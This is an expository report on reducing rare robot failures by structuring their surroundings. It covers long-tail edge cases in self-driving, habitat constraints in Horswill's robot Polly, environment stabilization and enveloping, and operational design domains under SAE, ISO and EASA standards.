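# Structuring the environment to reduce rare robot failures

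## Rare failures and why they are hard to remove one by one

In robotics, structuring the environment means changing or restricting a robot's surroundings so that it encounters fewer kinds of situations. A welding arm in a car plant can make the same weld thousands of times because the production line brings every frame to it in the same position. Food-delivery robots stay inside small zones of a few cities, and some companies design whole warehouses around their robots. This matters because robots fail mostly in situations that are individually rare but very numerous.

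In a closed warehouse, a wheeled robot drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it across a flat floor to a worker. All the shelves have the same underside, and people stay out of the area while the robots run. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, reports that roboticists put the reliability of warehouse robots that pick up and move goods at over 99%, and possibly 99.9%. A robot tidying a bedroom in a home it has never been in has to put clothes into the laundry bag, toys into a drawer and sheets back on the bed. The most complete attempt at this that the survey found was a system that the company Physical Intelligence had trained on data from around 104 homes. It worked in unfamiliar homes, though often not on the first try.

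Part of that gap exists because picking up a box is simpler than making a bed, but Rivière and Denain also emphasize the surroundings. A warehouse stays much the same from day to day and its owner can design it around the robot, whereas people at home buy new pans, change the duvet and move the furniture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly reports that robots excel in controlled settings but succeed at only 12% of household tasks.

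### The long tail and its edge cases

A warehouse is a structured environment, meaning one that people have chosen, altered or policed so that a machine meets fewer kinds of situation. Homes and public roads are open worlds, meaning environments whose possible contents and events nobody can list in advance. The difference is one of degree, since even the best-run warehouses get torn parcels.

An open world is hard because of its long tail (some writers say "heavy tail"), the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. The name comes from the shape of a graph that ranks situations by frequency, with the rare ones trailing away to the right. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, complained that engineers constantly discussed the "long-tail challenge" but had never defined it.

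Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, explains the long tail of rare events with a lottery in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. Suppose someone tries to learn the payoffs of the American Powerball from the results of a million tickets. The sample will almost certainly contain no grand prize, which has odds of 1 in 292,201,338, and probably no $1 million prize either, so it will probably lack the outcomes that matter most. Severe crashes are also rare outcomes that matter a great deal. Koopman estimates that the risk of dying in a car crash over one mile is about the same as the chance of winning the grand prize with three tickets.

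Waymo, the robotaxi company, found hard situations in roughly one of every 3,000 miles in its driving logs. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles for 11 categories of hard situations, including construction zones, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, and debris or animals on the road. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. Most of the categories describe problems that the engineers already knew how to search for, so the figure provides little evidence of how often unforeseen situations occur.

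Most people use "edge case" to mean a rare or extreme situation. Koopman defines it more broadly, as anything the training data under-represents or leaves out. In conference slides titled *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, Koopman (2026) calls a person's sense of what is rare or extreme irrelevant. Bright yellow clothing such as a raincoat is ordinary, but Koopman's team once found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people wearing bright yellow, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones.

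Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) used a narrower definition in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They required an edge case to be rare and distinguished it from a "corner case", a combination of normal conditions such as an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. Koopman now holds that any mistake by a self-driving car, equipment defects aside, is an edge case by definition. Under this broader definition, the statement that edge cases cause the failures is true by definition, so it cannot count as a finding. The substantive claims are about how many edge cases there are and how fast engineers can remove them.

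Rare cases are numerous partly because the same familiar objects can call for different behaviour in different arrangements. Any decent training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs. If a stop sign's pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, a car should stop, let the person cross if they mean to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". The two scenes can look almost the same. A high-visibility vest or a view of the roadworks would help to tell them apart, but the roadworks may be around the corner. On a school bus, the same sign means stop when it is swung out and nothing when it is folded back.

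Fifty ordinary elements of a street scene make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, so a developer who has covered each one individually may have covered few of the triples that call for different behaviour. *Dash2Sim* (2026), which builds driving simulations from dashcam videos, uses work zones as a test because they combine rare objects (arrow boards, temporary signs), rare layouts (lane closures that contradict the map) and rare behaviour (workers directing traffic with paddles).

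### The heavy tail ceiling

In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a position paper of June 2018, Koopman (2018) argued that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by the obvious method of driving until something goes wrong, fixing it, and driving on. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop that October, Koopman (2018) gave the example of a developer whose car initially meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The developer drives a billion test miles, equal to about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The benefit of this testing depends on how many different kinds of surprise make up the initial rate.

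Suppose a car can meet N kinds of surprise, each at a rate of r per mile, so that at the start it meets N × r surprises per mile. After T test miles, the chance that a given kind has not yet appeared is about e^(−rT). If engineers perfectly fix every kind they have seen, the remaining rate is N × r × e^(−rT).

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between encounters with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
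| Miles between surprises before testing | 1 million | 1 million |
| Kinds seen in a billion test miles | practically all, about ten times each | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | about 22 billion | 1.01 million |

Both cars start with the same failure rate. The test programme removes almost all failures from the car with 100 kinds of surprise. In the car with 100,000 kinds, engineers find and repair about a thousand separate faults, but its failure rate falls by only 1%. On the same assumptions, halving that car's failure rate would take about 69 billion test miles.

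This argument is conditional, and Koopman presented it that way, because his slide attributing a heavy tail to the real world has a question mark in its title. Real roads presumably hold a mixture of common and rare surprises. Testing can catch the common ones, so safety improves quickly at first and then flattens out, hence the word "ceiling". The model also optimistically assumes that every fix works and breaks nothing else. Koopman, Kane and Black point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, in which case the test miles driven before the repair are no longer good evidence of safety. Surprises also arrive in clusters. A whole fleet can meet the same edge case, such as Halloween costumes or a flood, on the same day, before anyone has had time to fix it.

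Rarity slows down learning as well as testing. A neural network learns by averaging, over many samples, the direction in which each one would shift its parameters. If only one sample in a million comes from a dangerous moment, the others add noise to the average but no information about safety. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the estimate is then at least a million times what it would be if only the dangerous samples counted, provided that ordinary samples are as noisy as dangerous ones. They suggest training on the dangerous samples alone, which requires someone to identify them first.

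The best reply to Koopman is that edge cases share causes. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, a position paper largely from the chipmaker NVIDIA, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) begin by agreeing that fixing cases one at a time is slow. In their model, a system gets M equally likely situations wrong. Each round brings up one at random, and developers fix it with probability p. The expected number of rounds needed to fix everything is (M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M). With 1,000 situations and p = 0.5, that is about 15,000 rounds. The first repair takes two rounds on average, while the last takes 2,000 because almost every round brings up a situation that is already fixed. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem.

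Now suppose that the 1,000 situations fall into 100 groups of ten, each with a shared cause, and that developers try to fix the cause. Even if they succeed only a quarter of the time, the total drops to about 2,100 rounds. Chang and colleagues give the example of a Tesla that hit a parked fire truck in 2023 and another that failed in 2025 with a parked school bus. On their account, the underlying fault in both was a failure to stop for a public-service vehicle with people nearby, and engineers had patched only the fire-truck case. The example is weak because the evidence for a patch is that no more fire-truck crashes came to light, and the news reports they cite concern two different Tesla products, Autopilot in one case and FSD in the other. The calculation doesn't depend on this example, but the advantage disappears when the situations have little in common. Koopman's ceiling depends on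 how far the rare situations in real driving fall into such groups, which nobody has shown.

By 2026 Koopman no longer posed it as a question, writing that the number of edge cases is, for practical purposes, infinite, and that companies have learned this after spending tens of billions of dollars. Retraining does not always fix even a known case. One school district tried to help teach robotaxis to stop for its buses, without success. In the slides, Koopman extends the argument from cars to every AI system that acts in the physical world. Koopman grants that human drivers have edge cases too, and asks only that developers catch enough of them for the remaining risk to be tolerable. Koopman thinks this is easily a decade away, if it can happen at all. That forecast is based on robotaxi incidents in the news, and measurements of how often different surprises occur would be better evidence.

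### Small failure rates at large volumes

Warehouses have a milder form of the same problem. A robot that makes 1,000 picks an hour fails ten times an hour at 99% reliability and once an hour at 99.9%. Both rates sound excellent in a demonstration, but if a person needs two minutes to clear each failure, one attendant can look after three robots at 99% and thirty at 99.9%.

Real machines work at about this pace. ABB says its *Robotic Item Picker* makes up to 1,400 picks an hour with accuracy above 99.5%, which still allows nearly seven errors an hour at peak speed. In VentureBeat's *As robotic grasping improves, rivals debate the metrics of success* (2020), Peter Chen, chief executive of the robotics company Covariant, called picks per hour a "retired metric" and preferred to count how often a human had to step in. Lael Odhner of the rival firm RightHand Robotics agreed that interventions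 could hurt productivity, but objected that customers pay by the item, so total throughput still matters.

High volume also exposes faults that no trial would find. Plus One Robotics' warehouse robots have made more than two billion picks, which at a 99.9% success rate would have meant more than two million failures. Its vice president of operations, Christina Gomez-Terry, told Robotics & Automation News (2026) about hoses that tear after half a million cycles, not always in the same place and in ways that engineers can't reproduce in the lab. At 1,000 picks an hour, half a million cycles take about three weeks of continuous running. Gomez-Terry also warned that robots should be designed to run for at least an hour between interventions, because adding that endurance later is clumsy. At the same speed, this requires a success rate of at least 99.9%.

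A failed pick usually takes up a few minutes of someone's time. A car in traffic cannot always stop and wait, and its worst failures kill people. Developers therefore measure the reliability of picking robots in hundreds of picks between failures, and that of cars in hundreds of millions of miles between fatal crashes.

### Three ways to respond

Developers can make the robot more general so that it copes with situations outside its training, as Physical Intelligence is trying to do in unfamiliar homes. They can have a person step in when the robot gets stuck, as robotaxi companies do with remote assistants. Or they can change the surroundings so that fewer edge cases arise, which is the approach the rest of this report covers.

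Structuring the environment is appealing because nobody has to find the edge cases first. A fence that keeps pedestrians off a site removes both the pedestrian situations engineers know about and those they have never imagined. Smaller changes also help. Gomez-Terry describes a warehouse that installs a robot in one of its 16 lanes and learns from the robot's failures that a certain type of parcel causes trouble in every lane. Staff had been coping with it without complaint. The operator can then deal with that type of parcel across the whole building, which speeds up all 16 lanes.

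Restriction also has limits. *Dash2Sim* notes that the distribution of driving situations stays heavy-tailed even after a developer has fixed the conditions in which a car may operate, so each extra hour on the road yields mostly common scenes and the rare ones become steadily more expensive to collect.

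## How surroundings can be fitted to a machine

A fence can keep out situations nobody has imagined, but whoever puts it up has to know what the robot inside relies on. A robot may need a flat floor, even lighting or shelves of one height, and these requirements may not appear anywhere in its program. Horswill's *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* shows one way to uncover such dependencies by analyzing the navigation system of Polly, a mobile robot that gave simple tours of the MIT AI laboratory in the 1990s.

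### Polly and the carpet

To avoid obstacles, Polly had to turn towards whichever side had more free floor. A common way to find free floor is stereo vision. Two cameras photograph the scene, software matches edges and other features between the two images, and the shift of each feature gives its distance. The software then projects these points down onto the floor, and any patch where none of them lands is free. The matching takes a lot of computation. It also fails on floors with no visible features, such as the laboratory's carpet, which looked blank from a distance. Engineers can fix this by having the software fill in a flat surface wherever it finds no features. That works in an office but would be disastrous at the edge of a smooth cliff, so even this supposedly general method contains an assumption about where people will use it.

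Polly's software used the blank carpet to find free floor. It scanned each column of pixels from the bottom of the image upwards until it reached visible texture, such as the foot of a chair. The height of the blank stretch indicated how much floor was free in that direction, and Polly turned towards the side with the tallest blank stretches. A low-end personal computer could do this in real time.

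The shortcut works because more distant obstacles always meet the floor higher in the image. If a level camera with focal length f stands at height h, a point on the floor at distance n appears f × h / n below the horizon. For a camera half a metre up with a focal length of 500 pixels, an obstacle one metre away meets the floor 250 pixels below the horizon, one at two metres 125 pixels below, and one at five metres 50 pixels below. Horswill proves that this ordering also holds for a camera tilted towards the floor. Polly only had to compare left with right, so it could use any measure that always rises with distance instead of distances in metres.

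The rule works only when obstacles rest on the floor. The edge of a shelf 25 centimetres up and one metre away appears 125 pixels below the horizon, the same place as the base of an object on the floor two metres away. A robot using Polly's method would overestimate its distance from the shelf by a factor of two.

Horswill calls the set of environments in which a machine works its habitat. A habitat constraint is a property of the surroundings that the machine relies on, such as the flat floor. Two mechanisms are conditionally equivalent given a constraint C if they behave equivalently in every environment that satisfies C. The analysis starts with a general mechanism g, such as the stereo system, and replaces it piece by piece with something cheaper. Each replacement is valid under its own constraint. If n replacements lead to the specialized mechanism s, then

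H(s) ⊇ H(g) ∩ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

where H stands for habitat. The specialized machine works at least wherever the general one would have worked and all the constraints hold. It may work in other places too.

Polly's entire navigation system depends on five constraints. The last column of the table lists what an engineer would have to put back if a constraint failed.

| Property of the surroundings | What it allowed | What to put back without it |
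|---|---|---|
| Flat floor with every object resting on it | Height in the image replaces computed distance | A distance measurement such as stereo |
| Plain carpet and textured obstacles | A texture detector separates obstacles from floor | Another cue, such as colour |
| Corridors that meet at intersections, with the goal at one of them | Planning over a small map of corridors replaces planning over every position and heading | A geometric path planner |
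| Corridors laid out as a grid | The robot heads north if the goal is to the north, and so on, with no planning | A route planner for the corridor map |
| A robot that soon faces the way it is going | Its heading serves as the record of its current action | A place in memory for that record |

On a boldly patterned carpet, the robot treats clear floor as blocked because its texture detector registers the pattern's edges as obstacles. Height in the image still measures distance, so if the carpet has a distinctive colour, an engineer can replace the texture detector with a colour detector and leave the rest alone. A robot that has to cross both plain and patterned floors could switch between the two detectors, provided it has enough information to choose.

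The carpet does not have to be completely free of pattern. A fine weave does no harm, because the detector can ignore markings below a certain size. The proof also assumes even lighting, so the detector could register a hard-edged shadow as an obstacle. It is more dangerous for the detector to miss a real obstacle, which happens when a plain object has the same brightness as the carpet and nothing in the image marks where the floor ends.

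An engineer can use this kind of analysis to predict which conditions will make a robot fail, but not how often they will arise. It is much harder to apply to a robot that learned its behaviour from data, because nobody derived that behaviour step by step from something more general. Horswill warned that designers may unconsciously choose test data that fit their hidden assumptions. The early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow had a hidden habitat constraint. Its developers had never written down that it needed surroundings where nobody wore yellow.

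### Regularities that people maintain

A plain carpet stays plain with little effort, but many useful regularities last only because someone keeps restoring them. Hammond (1990), in *Learning and Enforcement*, argued that people have imposed much of what looks like natural regularity in the world to make learning and planning easier. Hammond and Converse (1991), in *Stabilizing Environments to Facilitate Planning and Activity*, applied this idea to machines. They argued that an agent that works in one place for a long time can create and maintain regularities there instead of taking its surroundings as it finds them. They called this stabilizing the environment.

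Making toast shows how the agent gains by having fewer conditions to think about. A cook needs bread, butter, a knife, a working toaster, electricity and gravity. Converse and Hammond (1992) point out in *Preconditions and Appropriateness Conditions* that the list never really ends, because someone can always think of another fact that would ruin the plan. Yet a cook deciding whether to make toast thinks about two or three of these conditions at most. Gravity is always there, and the power is on because the household pays its electricity bill out of habit. The cook may look in the refrigerator for butter, or remember buying some. If the toaster turns out to be unplugged, the cook plugs it in.

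An agent has to look for the butter every time, but once it enforces a condition, as it does by paying the bill, it no longer has to consider that condition when deciding what to do. Converse and Hammond therefore advise an agent to start enforcing a condition if it often spoils a plan and the agent can control it. They also suggest using statistics to find and drop checks that always come out true. That is risky where failures are rare, because a condition that is false once in 100,000 tasks has a 99% chance of passing a thousand checks in a row.

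The regularities can also be customs. *Lifeworld Analysis*, by Agre and Horswill, uses the word "lifeworld" for an environment described in terms of the customs people follow in it, and its best example is hospital hygiene. Hospitals organize space and routine to limit the spread of germs, rather than monitoring every patient and treating each infection once it becomes severe. Staff can't look for contaminated surfaces, because contamination is invisible, so they keep operating rooms cleaner than hallways and disinfect everything periodically, whether or not it is dirty. They would keep washing their hands even if the hospital briefly had no patients. They take a tongue depressor to be clean if it is in its paper wrapper and dirty if it is in the bin, so they don't have to inspect it.

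Agre and Horswill built a program called Toast on the same principle. It simulates a short-order cook who makes several omelettes and pancakes at a time with no stored plan. The program picks an ingredient that is already cooking and looks up the next action in a table. In one version, all the spare eggs are in the refrigerator and every egg in the work area is in use, so the program doesn't need to store which egg it was working on. The simulation had no helpers, but in a real kitchen, if someone left a spare egg on the counter, the program would start cooking it.

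More recent programs have learned to stabilize their surroundings without being told to. Robohub's *emergent behavior by minimizing chaos* describes agents rewarded for reducing surprise. In a simulated world with changing weather, such an agent can increase its reward by building itself a house.

### Enveloping

Roboticists call the space a robot can reach its "envelope". The philosopher Floridi (2011), in *Children of the Fourth Revolution*, extended the word to surroundings that people have adapted to a machine's limited abilities. A dishwasher's envelope is a closed box in which water and detergent can clean plates without the machine having to recognize them. Factories build envelopes around their industrial robots. Floridi thought the same process had spread unnoticed to everything else, and that driverless vehicles were getting around more easily because their surroundings had come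 to suit them, not because they had become intelligent.

Floridi later redefined the envelope as the space within which a robot "can work successfully" (quoted in Loke, 2019, *Towards Robotic Things in Society*). This is almost the same idea as Horswill's habitat, except that somebody has to build an envelope, whereas a habitat may simply exist. Loke calls building an envelope "terraforming" and gives the example of beacons in a shopping mall that let robots and drones work out exactly where they are.

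*AI and the path to envelopment* (Robbins, 2019) turned the idea into an ethical test. People often cannot find out how a machine-learning system reaches its decisions. Robbins argues that this is acceptable if the system is inside a suitable envelope, and that building that envelope requires knowing the system's training data, inputs, outputs, function and boundaries. The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can clear one floor of a home of whatever might cause trouble, but a robot guiding a blind person around a city could meet anything. A humanoid robot washing dishes by hand might scrub a non-stick pan with an abrasive brush or put a tablet computer in the sink.

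Even with this condition, structured environments keep their main attraction, which is that nobody has to find the edge cases first. The vacuum cleaner's owner only needs to know that the robot requires a clear floor, not which toys could end up there. Another option is to limit what a machine can do. As Robbins notes, the Go-playing program AlphaGo would be harmless even if someone fed it live video from all over the world, because it can only output a legal move in Go.

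Robbins is much stricter about cars. A true envelope for driverless cars would keep out pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, and its road signs would send signals to the cars. Robbins concludes that if this is too difficult to build, using the cars is unethical. Robotaxis have since gone into service among pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers, so a complete envelope was not necessary in practice. The ethical standard is also questionable, because it would rule out a car that crashed less often than human drivers.

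### Selecting, modifying and enforcing

The cognitive scientist Kirsh, in *Adapting the Environment Instead of Oneself*, gives a creature that fits its surroundings badly three options: adapt, move, or change the surroundings. People who deploy robots have the same options. Fitting the surroundings to a robot involves three operations, which are worth distinguishing because they require different resources and fail in different ways.

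**Selecting** means choosing the conditions in which a machine will work and refusing the rest. Kirsh calls this strategy "Just Say No". A beaver passes over a stream that would be too hard to dam, and a predator waits for the rain to stop before it hunts. Neither animal changes anything physical, but each faces easier problems than it otherwise would. A self-driving car's operational design domain, the stated conditions its maker designed it for, is selected in the same way. The refused tasks either go undone or someone else has to do them.

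**Modifying** means changing the surroundings so that a difficult task becomes an ordinary one. An animal that is fast on flat ground and clumsy on rocks can make a path through the rocks. A building manager can pay to replace a patterned carpet with a plain one so that a robot can cross a room it would otherwise have to avoid.

**Enforcing** means keeping the surroundings as the selection or modification left them. It is needed because tenants lay rugs on plain carpets and people leave tools out of place. Kirsh calls this "Routine Maintenance" and explains that however much an expert practises, some situations will still be new, and the expert may mistake them for familiar ones, with bad results. Maintenance makes such situations less likely, but it has to continue indefinitely, and a lapse on any one day can undo the benefit.

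Choosing among possible modifications is an optimization problem. In *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior* (Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020), the designer has an initial environment, a set of available modifications, a cost for each one, and a function that gives the environment resulting from any combination of them. The designer looks for the combination that minimizes both its cost and whatever the designer wants less of in the resulting environment. The search grows quickly, since 20 possible modifications make more than a million combinations.

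In their own work, O measures how far a robot's behaviour departs from what people expect. They imagine a restaurant robot that cannot pass between two tables and puzzles customers by taking a route around them. Two barriers would make customers expect that route. A designer could replace O with the failure rate and keep the rest of the method.

Kulkarni and colleagues identify two considerations that apply to any robot. First, the designer modifies the environment only once, whereas a robot without the modification needs extra effort on every task, so the case for modifying grows with repetition. Second, the designer must account for how much effort the robot's tasks take in the modified environment. Otherwise the best design could be a cage, which would prevent unexpected behavior but also stop the robot from delivering meals.

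### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a machine can meet a million rare kinds of situation, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million per task. Together they make up 1% of tasks. If the machine handles all ordinary tasks correctly and fails half the time in each rare situation, it fails 0.5% of tasks overall.

| | Share of tasks failed | Failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
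| No change | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| Engineers patch 1,000 kinds of situation | 0.4995% | 4,995 |
| A barrier makes 90% of the kinds impossible | 0.05% | 500 |
| The same barrier leaks on 0.1% of tasks, and the machine fails all of those | 0.15% | 1,500 |

In a million tasks, a thousand successful patches prevent five failures, while the barrier prevents 4,500. Even the leaky barrier prevents as many failures as 700,000 successful patches.

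The example assumes that the machine fails every time the barrier leaks, although it used to handle half of the rare situations. This is pessimistic but reasonable, because developers who trust a barrier may leave out whatever would have let the machine cope without it, much as Polly could measure distance only by height in the image. Under this assumption, leaks cause two-thirds of the remaining failures, so once the barrier is up, maintaining it better helps more than improving the robot. Halving the leaks would reduce total failures to 0.1% of tasks, while halving the machine's failures in the remaining rare situations would reduce them only to 0.125%.

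The result also depends on how the barrier removes the rare situations. If it modifies the surroundings, the affected tasks become ordinary and the machine completes them. If it works by selection, the machine rejects 0.9% of tasks to avoid failing at 0.45% of all tasks. Rejecting two tasks for each failure avoided is worthwhile if a failure means a crash, but not if it means a dropped parcel that someone has to pick up.

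By the same calculation, the leaky barrier saves $35,000 per million tasks if each failure costs $10. Ignoring upkeep, a barrier that cost $35,000 to build would pay for itself in 1,000 hours if a warehouse robot made 1,000 picks an hour, but would take about 274 years if a robot did ten tasks a day.

The model leaves out shared causes, which would make patching more effective. It also assumes that a single barrier can be found that removes 90% of the rare kinds of failure. It is easy to imagine a fence around a warehouse doing this, but hard to think of an equivalent for a home.

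### The argument and its weak points

The case for structuring a robot's surroundings can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. A machine's failures cluster outside its habitat.
2. People can keep the surroundings inside that habitat.
3. Their efforts to keep them there fail less often than the machine would fail without them.
4. What they exclude is not what they wanted the machine for.

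If all four are true, structuring the surroundings makes the machine fail less often at the job people want it to do, but each is open to objection.

The claim about clustering is true by definition if a habitat is the set of environments in which a machine works, because every failure then lies outside it. The claim is informative only if someone can describe the habitat in advance, by constraints such as a flat floor, and then some failures will occur inside it. The hoses that tear after half a million cycles do so in ordinary warehouses. The boundary may also be blurred. *Agents Habitats and Routine Behavior*, by Alterman and Zito-Wolf, describes an agent whose performance "degrades" outside the habitat it has formed, which suggests a gradual decline with no clear edge at which to build a fence. For machines that learn from data, nobody may know where the decline begins.

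Keeping the surroundings inside the habitat depends on how people behave. Agre and Horswill admit that their whole analysis assumes people use objects in customary ways, which they call a plausible first approximation. But people also open lids with spoon handles and fish acorns out of exhaust ducts with pens. These uses are sensible, but they will cause a robot that relies on spoons being in the drawer to fail. Walls and locked gates depend less on custom than rules do, so the problem is greatest in homes, offices and streets, where the robot's owner cannot lock other people out.

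Whether enforcement is more reliable than the machine is a question of fact, but the theorists support their answer more with examples than with counts of lapses. Hospital hygiene shows that people can maintain elaborate conditions for decades, but not how often someone forgets to wash their hands. The comparison also shifts as machines improve, so a barrier that made sense for one generation of robots may not be worthwhile for the next. In the worked example, a more capable robot that failed in only 5% of rare situations would fail 0.05% of tasks with no barrier, a third of the rate of the original robot behind its leaky barrier.

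The last premise fails whenever the excluded situations are the reason for having the robot. A guide robot that works only in cleared corridors is little use to a blind person who wants to cross a city, and a household robot that needs an empty floor cannot tidy a bedroom. Even when the owner is satisfied, other people may lose out. Floridi worried that machines would reshape the world and people would have to adjust to it, because nothing else would work. Robbins gives the example of drivers who cannot afford a driverless car and have to use crumbling roads while the money goes into infrastructure for driverless cars. A designer who counts only the price of the modifications will overlook the harm to those drivers.

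## Operational design domains

Companies that run automated vehicles on public roads cannot exclude other people or rebuild every street, so they rely mostly on selecting the conditions in which a vehicle may operate. They write down these conditions, called the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), and try to keep the vehicle out of all others.

### Definitions and current standards

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from J3016, the engineering association SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system "is specifically designed to function". These can include weather, area, time of day and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a sea port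 to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one set route and only in daylight.

SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 3 system drives by itself, but a person must be ready to take over when the system signals. A Level 4 system must be able to stop safely without human help. Both operate only inside their operational design domains, whereas a Level 5 system would have no such limits.

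DGITM (2022), a directorate of the French transport ministry, traces SAE's wording to a definition that the US Department of Transportation used in 2016. Neither definition gives a full list of what a manufacturer should specify. BSI (2020), the British standards body, filled this gap with PAS 1883, the first taxonomy of ODD conditions. PAS 1883 contributed to an international standard, ISO 34503 (*Road Vehicles*, 2023), which sorts the conditions into scenery (everything fixed in place, such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, light and data connections) and dynamic elements (other road users and the vehicle itself). BSI (2025) has since turned PAS 1883 into a guide to applying the ISO standard.

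EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses "operational domain" for the operating conditions of a whole system, such as an aircraft's landing aid, and ODD for a more detailed description of the conditions for the machine-learning component inside it. EASA wants the ODD to determine which training data developers collect and what the software monitors in flight. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper from the German Aerospace Center, says EASA gives developers no further guidance on defining either one, and proposes a table-based format.

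For road vehicles, the 2021 edition of J3016, the 2023 ISO standard and the 2025 BSI guide are the current versions in late 2026. EASA's guidance is still changing. Its second issue dates from March 2024, and in June EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that extends the guidance to operations with no person present. EASA (2026) still listed the third issue as proposed in a September conference paper.

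### Designed, actual and tested conditions

An ODD describes the conditions the developer designed the vehicle for, which may differ from those it encounters. ISO calls the conditions expected where a vehicle will operate its "target operational domain", and those around it at a given moment its "current operational domain". If a company designs a vehicle for light rain and sends it to a city with violent storms, the storms belong to the target domain but not to the ODD. ISO treats the target domain as a requirement that the ODD should cover in full, but accepts that the target domain is often larger. The vehicle then needs a safe response to conditions outside its ODD.

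The conditions in which the developer tested the vehicle may also differ from its ODD. An ODD can include night driving even if nearly all the tests took place by day. ISO therefore calls for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, where the vehicle should, for example, not start. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) describes how the mix of conditions within an ODD shifts as the world changes. If rental scooters start to clutter a city's pavements, a delivery robot's ODD can stay the same, but tests from before the scooters arrived become weaker evidence.

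### A specification for a delivery robot

The table gives an invented ODD for a small robot that carries meals along pavements. The last column shows how the robot could check each condition.

| Dimension | Limit | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One district of 3 square kilometres (a geofence) | Satellite positioning and a stored map |
| Type of path | Pavements at least 1.2 metres wide and marked crossings, with a gradient of up to 8% | Map and tilt sensor |
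| Weather | Rain below 2.5 mm an hour, no snow, air above 3°C | Rain sensor, thermometer and forecast |
| Light | Daylight or working street lamps | Light sensor |
| Traffic | Pedestrians and cyclists, but no dense crowds | Cameras and recognition software |
| Speed | Up to 6 km/h, or 4 km/h in rain | Wheel sensors |
| Infrastructure | Mobile data coverage and a ramp at every kerb | Modem and map |
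| State of the robot | Battery above 20%, clean cameras, working brakes | Self-tests |

ISO covers the vehicle's internal state in an annex, under the wider heading of "operational design conditions". The figure for rain follows one of ISO's examples. Under ISO's rules, listing a broad condition includes everything that falls under it, so an ODD that allowed "rain" without qualification would include a cloudburst.

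A specification that lowers a robot's speed limit only while rain is falling does not account for pavement that stays wet afterwards. An hour after a shower, the pavement is still damp but the rain sensor reads zero, so the robot speeds up from 4 to 6 km/h. If the wet surface halves the available friction, from a coefficient of 0.6 to 0.3, the robot's braking distance at 6 km/h grows from 24 to 47 centimetres. At 4 km/h, its braking distance on the wet surface would be 21 centimetres, slightly shorter than at 6 km/h on dry pavement.

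*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists what developers of autonomous vehicles should consider. It uses Canton Avenue, a very steep street less than four miles from downtown Pittsburgh, to show why an ODD needs more than a circle around a city centre. The upper half of the street is cobbled, and in winter cars slide down it, sometimes backwards. The robot's 8% gradient limit would exclude such a street if the map records gradients. The tilt sensor is a poor substitute for map data because it measures only the slope the robot is already on.

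The danger also depends on how the conditions combine. A robot can stand still on a 35% slope if the friction coefficient is 0.6, but if the coefficient is 0.3, it slides on anything steeper than 30%, however carefully it brakes. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) distinguish an ODD's taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which describes how they affect one another. They consider the relationships much harder to specify in advance. The delivery robot's table includes only one relationship, between rain and speed.

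Finally, the robot meets unannounced roadworks. The map shows a clear pavement, but a barrier blocks it and a sign directs pedestrians into the road. The table does not list roadworks. Under ISO's rule for zones, everything inside a zone belongs to the ODD unless the author has explicitly excluded it, so the robot is still within its domain. SAE takes the same view in an example where a vehicle meets unannounced construction "within its ODD", cannot get past and receives a new path from a remote assistant.

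If the ODD excluded roadworks, the developer would have to show that the robot can recognize them and stop, rather than that it can deal with them safely. The robot would still stop at the same barrier.

### What happens at an ODD exit

An ODD exit occurs when actual conditions stop matching the ODD. In one of ISO's examples, a vehicle may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. If it is travelling at 70 km/h when rain starts, its software has to measure the rain, compare the reading with the ODD and respond. Braking gently at 1.5 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about 5.6 seconds and 85 metres to slow to 40 km/h, and is outside its ODD throughout. ISO therefore wants the monitoring to predict an exit early enough for the vehicle to act before it happens.

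The software also has to determine whether the change matters, because SAE does not count every brief change as an exit from the ODD. SAE gives the example of a Level 3 motorway system that requires clearly visible lane lines. The system can use its map or follow the vehicle ahead when the lines fade for a short stretch, but it signals the person to take over when they disappear for longer. A manufacturer can also write tolerances into the ODD, such as allowing two minutes of heavy rain.

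If the vehicle cannot carry on as before, it has to fall back on something safer. ISO allows it to continue in a reduced mode, hand over to a person or stop. A handover takes time, so in an SAE example, a Level 3 vehicle that loses a radar sensor slows down but keeps driving for several seconds while the person takes control. A Level 4 vehicle may ask a passenger to drive, but cannot depend on the passenger agreeing.

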